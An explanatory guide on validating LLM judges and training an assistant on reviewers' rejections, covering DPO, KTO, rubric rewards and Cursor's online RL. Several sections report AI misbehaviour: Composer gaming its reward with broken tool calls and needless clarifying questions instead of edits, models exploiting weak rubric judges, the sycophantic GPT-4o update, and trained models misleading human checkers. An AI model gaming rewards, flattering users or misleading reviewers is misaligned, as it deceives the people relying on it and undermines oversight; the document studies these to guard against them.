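In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) asked 14 language models to judge feedback that models had written on 366 faulty programs by school students. Experts had marked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected less than 25% of the invalid ones. A judge with exactly those rates would agree with the experts on about 91% of comments, which is less than the 92.5% it would reach by accepting everything.

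Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but it accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. Voting didn't help much. A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid comments, and rejecting a comment whenever four judges objected raised that to 30.9%. These models are at least a year old, so current ones may do better, but the same arithmetic applies to any judge whose errors are rare and mostly in one direction.

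Cohen's kappa doesn't solve this, because it too depends on how common bad outputs are. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging the share of bad outputs a judge rejects and the share of good ones it accepts. This average is about 60% for the judge with Jain and colleagues' rates and 50% for one that accepts everything. It's a reasonable way to rank judges, but the shop should keep both rates, because a missed false promise does it more harm than an unnecessary check.

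### How well judges match experts

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges, including several released that spring, on three public tests. On MT-Bench, where judges choose between two chatbot answers, they agreed with people's preferences 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Part of that gap is probably because the agreement figures leave out comparisons that people called ties. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the labels about 96% of the time. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A shop therefore can't assume that a judge that ranks well on a public test will do as well on customer replies.

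Results from specialist fields vary just as widely. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement with experts of 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had models judge the same comparisons as medical specialists. The models mostly picked the same winner as the specialists but ranked the other tools differently. The average correlation with the specialists was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8, and slightly below zero for a panel of models.

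Experts also disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can do. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge comparing research reports agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with one another 58% of the time, but the study used only ten pairs of reports. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), by contrast, a judge grading how well models design experiments agreed less with two experts (correlations of 0.41 and 0.54) than the experts agreed with each other (0.73), though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

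Narrow questions seem to suit judges better. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), judges matched the combined verdict of five experts 89% and 92% of the time on two criteria. On a third, which used a five-level scale, they matched it 67% of the time and were almost always within one level. The judges agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. This fits the JudgeBench result and gives the shop another reason to ask about the refund rule rather than whether a reply is good.

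Matching verdicts, whether from running a judge twice or from asking a second model, don't show that the verdicts are right. Norman and colleagues found two judges that repeated their own verdicts almost perfectly while clearly favouring answers in a particular position. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), two judges agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every aspect of a literature review, including aspects where they matched experts poorly. Both may simply have favoured polished writing.

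### Correcting the error rate

Suppose the judge rejects 90 of a week's 1,000 drafts. Some of those 90 are acceptable and some of the other 910 are bad, so the 9% rejection rate doesn't reliably measure the share of bad drafts.

Let *e* be the true share of bad drafts, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false rejection rate. The judge flags a share *c* of the bad drafts and a share *f* of the acceptable ones, so

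flagged share = *c* × *e* + *f* × (1 − *e*) = *f* + (*c* − *f*) × *e*.

Rearranging gives

*e* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*c* − *f*) = (0.09 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) ≈ 0.078.

About 78 of the 1,000 drafts (7.8%) are bad. The judge caught about 62 of them, missed 16 and wrongly rejected 28 acceptable drafts. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for automated judges, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form used here.

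The uncorrected figure can also understate progress. If the flagged share falls by a third, from 9% to 6%, the corrected rate falls by half, from 7.8% to 3.9%. The correction is still needed when agreement is high. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that judges with "almost perfect" agreement could still make two equally good systems look different far too often.

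*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the formula in reverse, to convert a target for the true failure rate into a limit on the share of outputs the judge flags. If the shop will accept at most 5% bad drafts, the limit is 0.03 + 0.77 × 0.05, or about 6.9%. In practice the shop should aim for a lower share, because it knows the judge's error rates only roughly.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. With the shop's 100 bad and 400 acceptable test drafts, the interval around 7.8% runs from about 4.6% to 11%. With 100 of each, it runs from about 1.5% to 12%. The extra acceptable drafts help because most live drafts are acceptable, so a small error in the false rejection rate changes the estimate a lot. The paper's rule for dividing the labels suggests about four acceptable drafts for each bad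 one here.

The shop could also skip the judge and have people grade 500 randomly chosen drafts. If 7.8% were bad, the interval would run from about 5.8% to 10.5%, which is narrower than the judge's. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on a public set of chatbot comparisons and found that, for the same number of human labels, none of seven judges beat people alone, though one did on an easier test. For a single estimate, the shop may do better without a judge. The judge becomes worthwhile when the shop can reuse the same 500 labels every week, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

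### When the corrected rate is wrong

Dividing by *c* − *f* magnifies any error when the two rates are close. A judge that catches 30% of bad drafts and rejects 20% of acceptable ones has a gap of 0.10, so a one-percentage-point error in the flagged share moves the estimate by ten points. If the share of drafts the judge flags is lower than its false rejection rate, the formula gives a negative number. Zhang and colleagues' approval software flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the 23 defects.

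The judge's error rates may also change with the text it reads, which is harder to notice. Suppose the shop's new instructions produce warmer replies, and the change in tone causes the judge to catch only 60% of bad drafts and reject 1% of acceptable ones. If 7.8% of drafts are still bad, the judge flags 5.6% of all drafts. Using the judge's old error rates, the shop would estimate that only 3.4% of drafts are bad and conclude that it had cut errors by more than half, although the actual share had not changed.

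*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows this happening with real data. One judge's gap between catch rate and false rejection rate was 0.09 on one model's answers to biology questions and 0.38 on another's. A comparison that used one set of error rates for both models confidently ranked the worse model higher. Fiedler recommends measuring the gap separately for each model before using one set of rates for both. For the shop, that means having people label some drafts from both the old and new versions of the assistant.

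*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) makes the same assumption openly. The researchers used a judge to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had raised similar points. The judge recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the researchers used those rates to correct the judge's results on 65,704 pairs. The labelled set contained no pairs of two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that the same rates held for those pairs, which they call plausible but untested.

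Even for the same judge and assistant, old figures can become outdated when the mix of errors changes. If the judge is very good at spotting false refund promises, its catch rate will fall once the maintainer has fixed most of those, because the remaining errors are harder for it to spot.

### Edits that pass validation and still do harm

Someone will eventually edit the judge's rubric, perhaps because the reviewers' own criteria have drifted. The edit may pass validation and still make the judge worse on other kinds of cases. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) calls this rubric-induced preference drift. A conference abstract of the work is titled *When Rubrics Backfire*.

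The researchers built four pairs of data sets in which people had marked the more helpful or safer of two answers. In each pair, a team would validate its rubric on one set, the benchmark, and then use the judge on the other, the target. Each set had separate groups of 1,000 cases for editing the rubric, choosing a version (the validation cases) and final testing. They kept only edited rubrics that did at least as well as the original on the benchmark's validation cases, then chose the one that did worst on the target's validation cases.

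In the worst case, a safety task, the judge's benchmark accuracy rose slightly, from 68.6% to 70.6%, while its target accuracy fell 27.9 points, from 82.6% to 54.7%, which is not much better than chance. On helpfulness, the largest drop was 9.5 points. The edited rubrics didn't look faulty, and people who compared them blind with the originals tended to prefer them. In one example, the judge using the original rubric preferred a response that denied cheating at games and explained why cheating is unfair. With the edited rubric, it preferred a response that only denied cheating, because it treated saying less as safer.

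Ding and colleagues searched for edits that would do damage, so these drops show what validation can miss, not what usually happens. When they used the same kind of search only to improve the benchmark score, target accuracy changed by between −4.7 and +2.4 points. An edit made in good faith could still lower the shop's accuracy by a few points without anyone noticing.

The shift also affected models trained on the judge's labels. The researchers had the judge label 20,000 pairs of answers from each set and trained small models on the results. On the target tasks, another model preferred answers from the model trained with the edited rubric only about 40% of the time. The trained models also got worse on the benchmark tasks, although the judge's accuracy there had held up.

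Common precautions gave partial protection. A vote among three judges recovered at most 3.7 points. Requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark cut the largest helpfulness loss from 9.5 points to 4.3 but left the 27.9-point drop unchanged.

The shop would repeat this mistake if it validated an edit on questions about parcels and then used the judge on returns. Its testing group should include every subject the judge will grade, with separate catch rates for the important ones. After each edit, the maintainer should list the drafts whose verdicts changed and read them. If overall accuracy is the same but 30 verdicts have flipped, and most of them now favour shorter replies, reading those drafts lets her notice the shift.

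### How often to recheck the judge

When to retest the judge should depend mainly on what has changed. If the shop changes the judge's model, settings or instructions, it should rerun the testing group before relying on the new version. Fiedler notes that practitioners' guidance already recommends rerunning a changed judge on the same human-labelled cases. This takes minutes because the cases are already labelled. But after the shop has used the testing group to choose between judges several times, the group has become another tuning group and needs fresh drafts. If the assistant changes, old drafts won't show how the judge handles the new ones, so people have to label some new drafts.

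A judge can also get worse even when nobody at the shop has changed anything, because customers start asking about new products or the supplier updates a model. While reviewers still read every draft, the shop can compare their verdicts with the judge's each week with almost no extra work, as long as reviewers don't see the judge's verdict first. Once there are too many drafts for reviewers to read, they should check 100 randomly chosen drafts that the judge accepted each week.

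At a catch rate of 80% and an error rate of 7.8%, those 100 drafts will contain fewer than two bad ones on average, so one week's sample gives little evidence about the catch rate. Over four weeks, reviewers would expect to find about seven bad drafts, or about 20 if the catch rate had fallen to 40%, a difference they would be unlikely to miss. A smaller decline, say to 70%, would take months to detect this way. The shop should therefore also replace part of the testing group each quarter, when it issues a new version of the rubric, and measure both rates again.

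## Training the model on rejections

Suppose the shop has corrected its instructions, supplied the missing courier data and written code to count the days, and one fault remains. When a customer asks two questions, the assistant often answers only the first. The instructions include two worked examples and tell it to answer every question, but it still skips a question in three out of ten runs. Reviewers reject about 20 drafts a week for this.

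Training makes sense for an error like this. Better instructions haven't removed it, the criterion is stable because the shop will still want every question answered next year, and the shop will have about 1,000 cases within a year. The refund rule is a poor candidate because it may change. The draft that asked for card details is also a poor candidate because a model can learn almost nothing from one case.

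A thousand cases is still few compared with the experiments below, which mostly used several thousand to 20,000 prompts. Better examples can partly make up for having fewer of them. In *Evolving GitHub Copilot's next edit suggestions through custom model training*, GitHub reports getting better results from a small set of high-quality examples than from a larger, less curated one when training a model to suggest a programmer's next edit.

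The company's first attempt failed because its training examples were lopsided. They came from pull requests, which record finished changes and contain almost no cases where the right edit was no edit. The resulting model tended not to edit unfinished code and did worse than an off-the-shelf one. Similarly, if the shop trained only on messages with two questions, the assistant might start answering questions that nobody had asked. The training data should therefore include ordinary messages and good replies to them.

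The choice of method depends on what the reviewers recorded.

| What the log contains | Method | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| A corrected reply | Supervised fine-tuning | Makes the corrected wording more likely |
| A rejected draft and its correction | DPO | Makes the correction more likely relative to the draft |
| Only "accept" or "reject" | KTO | Makes accepted drafts more likely and rejected ones less likely |
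| Criteria | Reinforcement learning with rubric rewards | Favours new replies that a judge scores highly |
| A written reason | Self-distillation | Makes the words that the reason counts against less likely |

### Corrections and the DPO loss

In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates the corrections but isn't told what was wrong with the draft. GitHub found that imitation could show its model good edits but couldn't explicitly teach it what made an edit bad.

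Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) uses the rejected draft as well. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a number called the loss, which for one pair of replies is

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ) ] ).

The terms are:

- *x* is the prompt, including the customer's message, *y*⁺ is the correction and *y*⁻ is the rejected draft.
- π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training would write reply *y* to prompt *x*. π₀ is the same probability for the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training.
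- Each log ratio measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of that reply. Both start at zero.
- σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the result into a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that a reviewer prefers the correction.
- β is a positive number that controls how closely the model stays to the reference.

The loss starts at log 2, or about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the correction and halves that of the draft, the difference in square brackets becomes log 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the loss falls only to 0.63, so training still pushes strongly for further change. With β at 0.5, it falls to 0.41. A higher β therefore keeps the model closer to the reference, because smaller changes are enough to bring the loss down.

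DPO simplifies an older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a reward model to predict people's verdicts. They then train the language model to score well on the reward model while staying close to the reference. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains how DPO avoids the first step. For any reward *r*, the language model that best meets the second step's goal gives each reply a probability proportional to π₀ × exp(*r*/β). Solving for *r* gives β × log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when developers compare two replies to the same prompt, so they can train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that DPO performed similarly to or better than existing RLHF methods with almost no tuning.

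The loss depends only on the difference between the two log ratios. If training cuts the correction's probability to half its starting value and the draft's to an eighth, the difference is again log 4, so the loss is the same, although the model is now less likely to write the correction. The maintainer therefore has to read new drafts as well as watch the loss.

Pairs can also teach the model something the reviewers didn't intend. Every correction that answers a question the draft missed is longer than the draft, so a model trained only on those pairs may learn to write longer replies. The shop should add pairs in which the reviewer shortened the reply. Reviewers can also help by changing only the faulty part, since any words the two replies share at the start cancel out of the loss.

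### Accept and reject without a correction

Some companies' reviewers only click accept or reject, which leaves no pairs. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) can use single verdicts. Let *r* = log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)), the same log ratio as in DPO, and let *z* be a baseline that reflects how far training has moved the model overall. The loss for one draft is

λ₊ × (1 − σ(β(*r* − *z*))) if the reviewer accepted it, and

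λ₋ × (1 − σ(β(*z* − *r*))) if she rejected it.

Training reduces the loss by raising accepted drafts above the baseline and pushing rejected ones below it. The weights λ₊ and λ₋ set how much each acceptance and rejection counts. *MR-Align* (2025) notes that treating the two kinds of verdict separately works well when their numbers are unequal. In the week analysed earlier, the shop's reviewers accepted 850 drafts and rejected 130 because of the assistant's mistakes. Setting λ₋ to about 6.5 times λ₊ would give the two groups equal total weight. *KTO* (2024) found that the method matched or outperformed methods that need pairs, but notes that no single loss is best for every setting.

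The other 20 rejections that week weren't the assistant's fault, so they shouldn't go into the training data. If reviewers catch 70% of faulty drafts, about 56 of the 850 they accepted contain a fault. KTO would treat those drafts as good examples and make the model more likely to produce the errors that reviewers are worst at catching. The shop could remove drafts that led to complaints and have a second person check the rest of the training set, but some bad examples would remain.

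### Criteria as rewards

A rubric can supply rewards for replies that no reviewer has read. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a small model write 16 answers to each medical or scientific question. An automated judge scored the answers against criteria written for that question, and training favoured those that scored above the rest of their group. In one version, the reward was

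reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria.

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfall criteria, which are about avoiding a particular mistake, had a weight of 0.9.

As with the earlier weighted rubric, courtesy could offset a false promise under these weights, and training would then favour polite replies that make false promises. The shop should set the reward to zero whenever a reply breaks a disqualifying criterion.

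The best results came from a different version in which the judge read the criteria and gave one overall score. It beat training on a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on a multiple-choice science test, both in relative terms. One fixed list of general criteria did worse than criteria written for each question. The general criteria that suit the shop's live review may therefore be too broad for training. The case-specific criteria in its stored tests would be a better start, as long as the shop keeps separate cases for testing.

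The HealthBench score was 37.2% with or without pitfall criteria. A model had written the criteria, and Gunjal and colleagues suspect that it couldn't predict which mistakes mattered. The shop's rejection log contains mistakes that the assistant actually made, so criteria based on it might be more useful, but the experiment didn't test that.

### How models exploit a weak judge

One weakness of the 31% figure is that GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, was the judge in both training and the main tests. A model may learn to score well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure (reward hacking), and a test that uses the same judge can easily miss this.

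*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compares two copies of a small model, one trained with GPT-4o-mini as judge and the other with GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and costs more to run. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three leading models also graded the answers. The researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met but the whole panel rejected.

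With the weak judge, the share of these undeserved credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge lost a quarter of its gain later in training, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving. The weak judge's scores kept rising, so a team that watched only those scores would have had no reason to stop training.

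In about a third of the cases where a judge gave undeserved credit, the answer met only part of a criterion that required several things. In others, the judge credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted text that was on the right topic but lacked the required claim. The two judges made these types of error in nearly the same proportions, although the weak judge made about seven times as many errors overall. The shop could reduce the first type by splitting "explains why the coat can't be refunded and offers an exchange" into two criteria.

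A better judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves something out. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but the original model's when they didn't. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. No criterion in these data had a negative weight, and the gains came mostly from criteria about what an answer should include. The shop's two-question criterion is also of this kind, so the rubric needs other criteria about false statements and padding.

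Other recent work tries to detect reward hacking early. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades answers every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. The warning sign is a widening gap between the two scores, since a constant gap may only mean that one judge is more lenient. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge to study how the model learns to exploit them during training. It lists flattery, self-praise and excessive length among the usual tricks.

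Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a check that works without a second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how likely the model would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood closely tracked the panel's scores (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked at about the same point in training. A team can use this check to decide when to stop training, but would still have to find out what had gone wrong.

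### Written reasons

The most direct way to train on a written reason is to have a model revise the draft with it and then use the revision as an example. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, describe a method that skips the revision. It compares how likely the model was to write each word of its original reply with how likely it is once the follow-up message is in the prompt. For each token, the learning signal is

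log( π(token | prompt, feedback, earlier tokens) / π(token | prompt, earlier tokens) ).

Suppose the draft promises "a full refund" and the reviewer writes "sale item, exchange only". Without that comment, the model gives the word "refund" a probability of 0.60. With the comment in its prompt, it gives 0.03. The training signal is log(0.03/0.60), or about −3, so training makes "refund" much less likely at that point. The polite opening has about the same probability either way, so training barely changes it. The method is called self-distillation because the model, with the feedback in its prompt, acts as its own teacher.

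In one study, researchers trained four small models on about 14,000 real conversations in which the user had reacted in some way, such as by complaining or asking for a revision. One of them, Qwen3-8B, rose from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions and from 49.3% to 51.9% on a set of general requests. A smaller model gained eight points on the general requests but lost about one on hard mathematics and coding prompts. With unfiltered conversations, Qwen3-8B's gains shrank to about one point or less. These results are more hopeful than the earlier findings about noisy user feedback, but most of the improvements are modest.

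As a check, Kleine Buening and colleagues also trained the smaller model to imitate the chatbot replies in the same conversations. Its score on the general requests fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Some of those replies came from older models, and users had shown dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. The shop should also be wary of training on every reply it has sent.

The method also works only as well as the feedback. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that it has no way of separating helpful comments from attempts to push the model into bad behaviour. Their experiments on adapting to individual users used models to play the users. A reviewer's reasons are safer to train on than a customer's, but "sale item, exchange only" would still train a rule that may change into the weights. "You didn't answer her second question" is a better reason to train on.

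### Cursor Tab and the decision to stay silent

The coding company Cursor trains its Tab model on whether users accept or reject its suggestions. The model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day, a scale few others can match. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how the company trained the model to make fewer unwanted suggestions.

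Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 when the model shows nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only if *p*, the probability that the user accepts it, is greater than 0.25. Below that, the model gets a higher expected reward by showing nothing. In general, if the reward for an accepted suggestion is *a* and the penalty for a rejected one is *b*, the expected reward is positive when *p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*). Jain notes that the real reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of the suggestion.

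The shop could use the same calculation to decide when its assistant should let a person write the reply. Suppose writing a reply from scratch takes 15 minutes. An acceptable draft takes 8 minutes to check, which saves 7, while a bad one takes 18, which adds 3. Showing a draft then saves time on average if its chance of being acceptable is above 3/(7 + 3), or 30%. The shop should set the threshold much higher for refunds, because a false promise that a reviewer misses does more harm than losing three minutes.

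Training on these rewards requires data from the current version of the model, so Cursor had to release each new version to users before the next training step. Each round took one and a half to two hours.

Cursor reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If both are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01. The improvement came mainly from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected. That spares programmers much distraction, but it doesn't show that Tab's accepted suggestions got better. GitHub reports similar figures for its May release, with 18.8% fewer suggestions and a 23.2% higher acceptance rate, so the number accepted again barely changed.

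Both sets of figures come from the companies themselves, and an outside attempt to reproduce Cursor's method was inconclusive. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that similar training raised a small model's score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, above that of a model about twenty times its size. However, a language model stood in for the users and supplied both the rewards and the test scores, so such a large gain could partly be reward hacking.

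### Composer's five-hour cycle

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar system for Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain the cycle:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' work with the current version and turns their reactions into rewards.
2. It calculates how to adjust the weights and produces a new version.
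3. It runs the new version on a set of tests to look for significant regressions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

This takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions aday. The speed keeps the feedback relevant to the model in training, and Cursor needs a large volume of feedback because the signal is noisy. The shop's reviewers check only about 125 drafts in five working hours, so the shop couldn't copy this approach even if it had the engineers.

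Cursor compared versions in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. The share of Composer's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. These figures also come from the company itself, which gives no sample sizes or error ranges, so outsiders can't judge how much of the small changes might be due to chance.

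Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a command. Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor originally discarded examples in which the call was invalid. Composer learned to emit a broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure then didn't count against it. If a failure scores -1 and a broken call scores 0, the broken call is the better choice on any task where the expected reward is negative. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

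The other failure was harder to recognise. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It began asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Some of those questions were useful, since Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. But the reward never discouraged it from asking too many, and the share of replies with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

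Tab also gets zero reward for doing nothing, but this is harmless because an unwanted suggestion is worse than no suggestion. In Composer, the same reward can be a loophole because a user who gives it a task expects the task to be done.

### What users' ratings did to GPT-4o

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to hide, because people who need working code notice when they don't get it. They note that this holds only if the reward captures what users really want. Users' ratings can fail to capture this, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed.

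Besides adding thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward, OpenAI had changed the model's use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they may have caused the problem. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so it is unknown exactly how much they contributed.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But nobody had asked them to look specifically for sycophancy, and the A/B test suggested that users liked the new model. OpenAI released it because of those results, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped train the model, so it was unlikely to reveal that the model pleased people too much. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's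 first statement on the episode, admits that the company focused too much on short-term feedback.

Afterwards, the company said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a release even when the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to add an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

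*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar trade-off. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top satisfaction rating, far more than before. But in a marketplace scenario, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and true but misleading statements.

### Training that misleads reviewers

Training may also produce replies that mislead reviewers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Then 35 people checked the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students checked the programs, with ten minutes for each.

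Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points. People also became worse at recognising errors. They accepted wrong answers about a story 41.0% of the time before training and 65.1% afterwards. The rate for faulty programs rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained models invented more convincing evidence, and their faulty programs often passed the students' simple tests. The students spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

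The finding was alarming because the training looked ordinary. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and found that the training was not ordinary, as they report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The program had cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model in training therefore had little chance of answering correctly. The reward model didn't receive the story at all, so it could only reward answers for being plausible, whether or not they were correct.

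When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. Changing only the model and keeping the shortened stories improved accuracy little, but it was enough to stop rewards from rising as accuracy fell. The researchers reran only one of the three experiments and didn't repeat the human part. They don't dispute that training on human approval can encourage models to mislead people, and they point out that this has happened in real products.

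The critique greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect. But people did accept more wrong answers from the models that Wen and colleagues trained, so the experiment is still good evidence of what happens when a judge lacks the facts. The shop could easily make the same mistake by training its assistant with a judge that sees the reply but not the order. Such a judge can't tell a correct refund from a false promise, so training would favour whichever reply sounded better.

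### Preparing for a training run

Before training, the shop should list everything that can happen to a draft and decide how each outcome will count. Both of Composer's failures began with an outcome that carried no penalty.

| Outcome | Tempting treatment | What training could encourage | Safer treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software can't display the draft | Discard it | Unreadable drafts in difficult cases | Count it as a rejection |
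| The draft asks the customer an unnecessary question | Accept it, since it says nothing false | Questions instead of answers | Reject it under a separate criterion |
| The reviewer fixes the draft and sends it | Count it as accepted | Faults that are quick to fix | Count it as a rejection with a correction |
| The assistant leaves the reply to a person | Ignore it | Avoiding hard messages | Give it a small cost, based on staff time |

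The maintainer should also track how often the assistant asks questions, how long its replies are and how many messages it leaves for people to handle. A sudden change in any of these may reveal a loophole that isn't on the list.

The shop also needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on its reviewers' ordinary verdicts. Suppose 186 drafts a week are bad and reviewers catch 70% of them, or 130. If training leaves the number of bad drafts unchanged but makes their errors harder to spot, and the catch rate falls to 50%, reviewers will reject only 93. Rejections would fall by more than a quarter even though the assistant was no better. Customer complaints, automatic checks against the order, and slow second readings of randomly chosen accepted drafts could each reveal the problem. Seeded errors could too, if the shop makes new ones from the trained model's own mistakes, because old ones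 may be easier to catch than the errors the new model makes.

The reward can also include automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites a study in which a mix of checkable rewards and rubric rewards worked better than either alone. In the shop, code could check the return deadline while a judge decided whether the reply had answered both questions. The shop should still keep at least one measure out of training, because a model can learn to satisfy any signal it trains on.

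The new model should pass several tests before it replaces the old one. The shop can run the hidden regression cases, use a judge that wasn't used in training, and have reviewers compare drafts from both models without knowing which is which. It can then use the new model for a tenth of live messages, with a person still reading every draft. The version it tests should include all the planned changes, because OpenAI's changes had each looked fine on their own. If an experienced reviewer says the new drafts feel wrong, the shop should find out why before the release, even if the scores are good.

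Many training runs will produce nothing worth releasing. GitHub evaluates candidate models with tests on stored cases, trials by its own engineers and A/B tests. One summer it tried nearly thirty candidates and found none good enough to replace its existing model. A team that can afford only one training run should probably spend the money on something else, such as a better off-the-shelf model.

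Finally, the shop must be able to go back to the old model. It should keep the old weights and the instructions and settings that worked with them, because instructions written for the new model may not suit the old one. It should also decide in advance what would trigger the switch back, such as three false promises reaching customers in a week, and who can order it outside working hours. Someone should practise the switch before the release, when a mistake would do no harm.

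## Measuring whether errors stop recurring

After changing the assistant, the maintainer will probably look first at the rejection rate. Suppose reviewers rejected 60 drafts a week for wrong refund rules before she corrected the instructions, and 30 a week afterwards. The fix may have removed half the errors, but several other explanations fit these figures.

### Why a falling rejection rate proves little

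Leaving aside good drafts that reviewers reject by mistake,

rejections = drafts on the subject × share that are faulty × catch rate.

Before the change, the number of rejections might have been 250 × 34% × 70%, or about 60. Halving any of the three figures halves the rejections. The catch rate may drop because reviewers are tired, more lenient or hurrying to shorten the wait, which is why the shop needs seeded errors. The number of drafts about returns may drop because a sale has ended. Even the share of faulty drafts may drop only because customers are asking easier questions.

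When verdicts are optional, the rejection rate also depends on who the users are. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) studied an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about patient records. Users clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on 1,196 of 74,729 exchanges (1.6%). Nurses clicked relatively often, while residents (doctors in specialist training) used the assistant a lot but seldom rated it. Knowing a user's role and department made a thumbs-down easier to predict, so a change in who uses the assistant could change its rejection rate.

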